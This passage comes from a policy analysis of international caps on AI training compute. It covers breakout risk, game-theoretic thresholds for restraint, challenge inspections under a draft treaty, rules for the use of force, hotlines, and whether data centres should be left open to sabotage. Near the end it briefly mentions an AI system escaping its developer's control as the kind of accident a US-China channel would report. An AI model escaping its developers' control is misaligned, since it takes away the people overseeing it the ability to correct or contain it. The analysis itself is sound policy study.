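| Cap | 2% | 5 years | 10% |
| Cap | 2% | 10 years | 18% |
| Cap | 2% | 20 years | 33% |
| Cap | 1% | 20 years | 18% |

With these figures, a cap is less than half as dangerous as a race in any one year, but more dangerous in total if it has to last four times as long. Its total risk stays below the race's for almost 13 years and exceeds it after that.

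But the 23% excludes the risk from the system that the race produces. If that system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk of the race rises to 30%. A 14% chance would make the race as risky as the 20-year cap, and a 20% chance would raise its total risk to 38%. Somebody may also build the system after the cap ends. If 20 years of safety research had reduced the chance of catastrophe to 5%, the cap's total risk would be 37%, and a race would be riskier only if its system had more than an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe.

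These sums treat every disaster as equally bad, but a limited cyberattack on a data centre is much less serious than a nuclear war, which is less serious than human extinction. Someone who believes a race has a substantial chance of ending in extinction could reasonably prefer a cap even if it carries a higher total risk of conflict. However, a cap that breaks down peacefully would probably lead to a race, so the cap's total should include some of the race's risk.

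The yearly risk of a cap will probably also rise, because better algorithms and more chips shorten breakout time. Suppose it is 1% a year for ten years and 5% a year for the next ten. The total risk is about 10% after ten years and 46% after 20. A cap can therefore be a good choice for ten years even if it is too risky to keep for 20, provided governments can find a safe way to end or replace it.

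### Which assumptions change the answer

Breakout time and monitoring both affect x in Abraham and colleagues' model. If a breakout is slow or inspectors catch it early, a country that complied has a better chance of still coming first. The first-mover advantage is A − B, and the risk of losing control of AI is a large part of c. The table changes one of these at a time, starting from the example with c at 25:

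| Change | A country should hold back if the chance of its rival moving is below |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Slower breakout or better monitoring (x rises to 40%) | 76% |
| Faster breakout or worse monitoring (x falls to 5%) | Never |
| First-mover advantage falls from 60 to 30 | 64% |
| First-mover advantage rises to 90 | Never |
| Shared cost rises from 25 to 50 | 64% |
| Shared cost falls to 15 | Never |

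None of the changes that end restraint is extreme. In each of those rows, a country should accelerate even if it is certain its rival will comply, so reassurance would not help.

A large first-mover advantage makes a cap more fragile but also makes a race more violent, so it doesn't by itself show which is more stable. With a large advantage, a long breakout time and good monitoring, a cap looks much better than a race, because governments have a lot to fear from each other and can see a breakout coming. If the advantage is large but breakout takes only two weeks, a cap postpones the danger but may make it more sudden. If the advantage is small, as Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence suggests, there is less reason to fear either a cap or a race.

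A higher risk of losing control of AI strengthens the case for a cap, because it makes the outcome of a race worse. But that risk can keep governments complying with the cap only if they believe in it. Even then, it may discourage them from restarting their own training to punish a cheat, as the analysis of first defectors showed. The worst combination is a serious risk that leaders dismiss, because the world would then need a cap that governments saw little reason to keep.

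Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Vaynman and Volpe think AI is closer to the opposite case, in which military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used in the economy. Vaynman and Volpe's description fits today's industry better, since companies train their most advanced models to sell them. A strict cap might move the industry towards Katzke and Futerman's description by making very large training runs rare and suspicious.

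Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on development can work in the long run, because they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have to watch far more than a few large data centres, and the next breakout might come from a party that had not signed any agreement.

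## Measures that reduce the pressure to act first

Governments may be unable to lengthen a short breakout time, but they can make waiting less dangerous. Schelling's game shows how much different changes would help. In the earlier example with a very short breakout, a government would move if it thought its rival was more than 17% likely to do so. That threshold rises if moving alone brings less or being caught waiting costs less:

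| Change | The government should wait if the chance of its rival moving is below |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Moving alone is worth 3 instead of 6 | 26% |
| Being caught waiting is worth −6 instead of −18 | 33% |
| Both | 47% |

Other measures leave these values alone and give a government more time to work out whether its rival is really about to move.

### Riding out an attack

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond, instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for AI in a similar way, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. Their goal is to avoid a disaster during the AI race, not to win the race or slow it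 down.

Resilient data centres would reduce the pressure to strike first because an attacker would gain less by destroying some of them and the victim would lose less. Countermeasures address the other fear, that a rival will complete a dominant system. A government that expected to hold out for several months against whatever that system produced could wait for proof before acting. But countermeasures are hard to prepare because nobody knows what weapons such a system would design. Some could also look threatening, as partial missile defences did in Kent's analysis.

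Protection deters an attacker only if the attacker would lose something by attacking, as Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Suppose destroying a rival's data centres would be worth 50, and better defences cut the chance of success from 60% to 10%, so the expected gain falls from 30 to 5. A government that would lose 20 through sanctions and broken alliances after a missile strike no longer has a reason to launch one, but it might still try a cyberattack if it would lose only 1 by doing so. Mueller also warns that defenders bear most of the burden in advance, partly through slower AI work, and that an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains.

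Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, proposes an alternative to MAIM centred on resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The proposal combines protected AI sites with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would have each side constantly threatening to strike first.

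Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment offers total dominance. This is plausible for open development, but a breakout could bring the sudden jump that Mazarr considers unlikely, because chips would have accumulated while the limit was in force. Continued investment would also have to take a different form under a cap, because the cap would stop both countries from training better models.

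### Threats and promises

A government can also deter attacks on its data centres by threatening to retaliate, which reduces what an attacker can expect to gain. This may cost less than protecting everything, because countries like the United States already have the forces to retaliate. According to Mueller, the difficulty is making the threat believable. Nuclear weapons probably discourage an attack that would cripple a country's whole AI industry. Below some level of damage, nobody would expect a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure in advance where that level is. Stating exactly which attacks would bring retaliation makes the threat clearer, but it also shows the rival how much damage it can do safely.

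Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough to deter an attack. A country with 100,000 chips might accept losing them all if it could destroy a rival's million, because it would no longer be behind. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous may ignore any threat, so Mueller sees better methods of tracing attacks as a clear benefit.

Reassurance makes peace more attractive or makes the rival seem less likely to move. Mueller's examples include joint work by American and Chinese AI companies and more openness about each country's projects. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only while the recipient behaves well. If one country gives another technology worth 30 on the day a cap begins, the recipient keeps all of it after breaking out. If it instead provides 3 a year for ten years, a recipient that breaks out after two years gives up 24. But a government that expects the cap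 to collapse will also expect the rewards to stop, so they may have the least influence in a severe crisis.

The promise Mazarr proposes would be easy to make, though Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. The promise also conflicts with any cap that states enforce with threats of force. The two governments could limit it to projects that comply with the cap, but its value would then depend on how they judged compliance.

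### Inspections against the clock

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets deadlines for dealing with suspicions. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approves the visit, the accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

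If the council takes two days to decide and the inspectors need three days on site, the whole process takes 11 days. If the accuser complained on the first day of a 15-day breakout, that would leave four days to respond. If the accuser took five days to notice the breakout, the process would finish a day too late. Scher and colleagues give a state five days to explain itself, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and say that even five may prove too long.

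The council may be a bigger obstacle than the deadlines. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to approve each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own sites. Blocking a visit would look suspicious, but Iraq showed that a frightened state can have reasons other than hiding a violation for keeping inspectors out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, avoids this problem. A member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no member has demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser that finds nothing embarrasses itself and helps clear its suspect. It may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused can demand an inspection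 in return. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury but invited the convention's experts to take samples in England instead of demanding access to Russian sites.

The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but it did not deter Syria. According to international investigators, Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, more than three years after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

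Inspection requests during a crisis might seem less hostile if countries also inspected each other in quiet years. Under the INF Treaty, each superpower could at first make 20 short-notice visits a year to the other's declared sites. Both did so routinely, so a visit did not imply an accusation. The draft AI treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and members could use some of them when there was no crisis.

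Inspectors would have to move quickly, because a data centre is easier to clear of evidence than a chemical plant. Chemicals can leave traces for weeks, whereas operators can halt a training run at once and send the model elsewhere. Sending a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than half an hour, and searching vehicles at the gate would not detect it.

### Who judges the evidence

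Inspections calm a crisis only if the United States and China both believe the results. Scher and colleagues would create a technical body to monitor chips and collect reports from governments and whistleblowers. It would share everything it learned with both countries, and each would also check compliance for itself. This protects both against biased or careless inspectors, but in a crisis each might trust only its own analysts. Scher and colleagues hope that tight deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

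The technical body would have more influence if members agreed beforehand which tests it would run after an alarm and how to interpret the results. Frightened officials would then have less room to treat every doubtful result as a sign of danger. The body could also check whether the same lawful work had set off several alarms. Such checks reduce the risk of a false accusation, but they take time.

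The draft includes a rule that could make up for this. If the technical body can't be confident that certain chips are complying, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A suspected breakout at a declared site would therefore stop while the inspectors worked. If the suspicion were wrong, switching off 100,000 chips for ten days would waste about $48 million of computing, at $2 per chip per hour. Replacing those chips after an air strike would cost about $3 billion.

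But either government could veto the order, and one close to war might refuse to give up chips its armed forces were using. The rule also wouldn't stop a run that used chips inspectors didn't know about.

### When the draft treaty allows force

If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which can include force. The rules for these are more detailed than in most arms control agreements:

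| Question | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Who can act? | Any member, without the council's prior approval |
| Against whom? | Any state or group, including non-members |
| On what evidence? | "Credible evidence" of prohibited work aimed at superintelligence, or of an imminent intention to do it |
| What should come first? | Steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in urgent cases |
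| What can the attacker do? | Sabotage AI projects, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware and facilities |
| What must it make public? | Its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping |
| When must it stop? | When the coalition confirms that the work has ended, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed |
| Can the target retaliate? | Members agree not to if the attack followed the rules |

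A short breakout time weakens several of these limits, since almost every case would count as urgent. A government could also act on signs of an imminent breakout, when the evidence is likely to be weakest. Under the draft, members are to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A state that exceeded a training limit to save money, as the Soviet Union apparently did with its radar at Krasnoyarsk, could become a lawful target.

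Under these rules, the United States and China would each need the other's consent to inspect its data centres, but not to bomb them. Under a safer treaty, inspections would go ahead automatically, and members could use force only after the suspected state failed or refused one. A state has only 24 hours to admit inspectors, so a refusal would quickly become clear even during a 15-day breakout.

The council would review each attack afterwards and could punish unnecessary ones. But it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate might keep a justified attack from growing into a war, but it also makes a mistaken attack less risky for the attacker, which makes attacking first more attractive. A nuclear power that knew it had complied would probably retaliate anyway.

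Barnett and Scher suggest making escalation less abrupt. No response should be much harsher than the one before it, and each side should know which violations lead to which responses. They also want clear ways for both sides to back down. These measures would give a government options other than waiting or attacking, as long as the breakout time was long enough for several steps.

### Restarting together

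Governments would have less reason to rush to abandon a failing cap if they had already agreed on how to end it. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for agreeing to lift the restrictions they propose. Researchers would need a record, over several years, of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. There would also need to be strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop advanced AI.

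A state that wanted to leave the treaty sooner would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Other members could still attack it after it left if it worked towards superintelligence. These rules suit a treaty that treats superintelligence as a threat to everyone, but a government that believed its rival was cheating would have no lawful way to keep up, so it would probably ignore the rules.

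An alternative would be a common restart, similar to the joint rearmament that Schelling suggested for a disarmed world. If one member left, the limit would rise for everyone on the same dates, with inspectors still in place. If the limit started at 10²⁴ FLOP and tripled every 90 days, it would pass the 5×10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier examples after six increases, or about 18 months.

A government that had waited would restart alongside its rival, so it would lose much less if the rival moved first. If the payoff for waiting while the rival moves rose from −18 to −2 in Schelling's game, the government could tolerate a 50% chance that its rival would move. But the procedure works only if the rival leaves the cap openly and respects the schedule. A secret violator would keep its head start, and an easier exit might tempt governments to leave over disputes that the cap would otherwise have survived.

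### Hotlines and the US-China incident channel

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. President Johnson used it in the Six Day War of 1967 to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft taking off in the eastern Mediterranean were going to help the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

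A hotline could serve the same purpose under a compute cap. A government that had to move 20,000 chips out of a threatened building could tell its rival first and invite inspectors to follow the trucks. The invitation matters because a cheating government could give the same explanation. An explanation the rival can check makes a false alarm less likely and shortens the time needed to decide.

Warnings also have to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear command case. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February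 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders may have wanted to show displeasure or agree on a position first, but a delay of several days could use up the whole response margin under a cap.

The new US-China channel for reporting AI incidents grew out of economic talks in New York in September 2026, where officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and lists mistrust among the obstacles. The White House announced the channel on 25 September and China confirmed it the next day. *Before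 the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents' summit that week produced no formal AI agreement, and argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis starts.

The channel had been announced but not set up by 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Bessent described it as something the United States and China planned to establish, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. There is therefore no record yet of how it performs. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* don't define an incident or specify who would answer a message.

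The channel seems best suited to accidents, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, because both governments would want to know about them. An accusation of cheating is harder to handle, since the accused may have a reason to lie. Practice handling accidents could still help with accusations, because officials would already know whom to contact and how quickly to expect a reply.

### Should data centres be easy to destroy?

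A cap is easier to enforce if rivals can disable the data centres used for a breakout, but the same ability lets them attack a country that is complying. To delay a short breakout for long, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of a country's chips. The threat of enforcement would therefore be serious only if data centres were very exposed, which would also make a first strike tempting.

Barnett and Scher think a world restrained by threats of sabotage could be stable only if each side could see the other's AI projects and reliably sabotage them. They therefore ask how to expose projects to sabotage "by the right actors", and what would be an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". One agreement they raise is a ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Mazarr, by contrast, recommends hiding, hardening and dispersing AI facilities.

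AI projects need enough computer security to stop terrorists from stealing their models, but rival governments must still be able to get in and sabotage them. There may be no level of security that meets both requirements. Even if there is, it might not last, because each act of sabotage shows the victim which weakness to fix. Barnett and Scher ask whether rivals would eventually run out of ways to sabotage a project.

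Both views have support from the Cold War. Mazarr points to the weapons that could survive an attack, while Barnett and Scher point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences that might have undermined deterrence. These examples are compatible because the superpowers protected their weapons and left their cities exposed. Data centres are more like the cities because they can't fire back, and this is a good argument for leaving them exposed. But a government that destroyed a city could expect to lose cities of its own, whereas one that secretly sabotaged a data centre might escape retaliation and win the AI race.

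Mueller concludes that "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Which to favour depends on whether a mistaken attack or a successful breakout is the greater danger. Suppose exposing data centres raised the yearly chance of a mistaken attack by three percentage points and cut the yearly chance of a successful breakout by two. Exposure would then be worthwhile only if a breakout was more than 1.5 times as harmful as a mistaken attack. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction would easily accept that it is, but those who think the first country to build it would gain only a modest advantage might not.

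Governments may be able to protect the computing they need in a crisis without also protecting an attempt at breakout. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A government could keep chips with slow connections in hardened sites, to continue running permitted models during an attack, and leave its faster clusters exposed. A rival could then stop a training run without disabling everything else, and would have less to gain from an unprovoked attack. This arrangement would fail if somebody found a good way to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts such research. Engineers could also undermine it by installing faster cables in the hardened sites, though inspectors might notice.

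Another option is to disable chips without destroying them. The draft mentions hardware that would let the council switch chips off remotely. If the switch always turned off both countries' chips together, neither country could use it to take the lead, and both could easily reverse a mistaken shutdown. But a country with secret chips could use the switch to stop its rival's work while its own hidden run continued. If either country hacked the switch, it could disable the other's chips at the start of a war without a missile strike.
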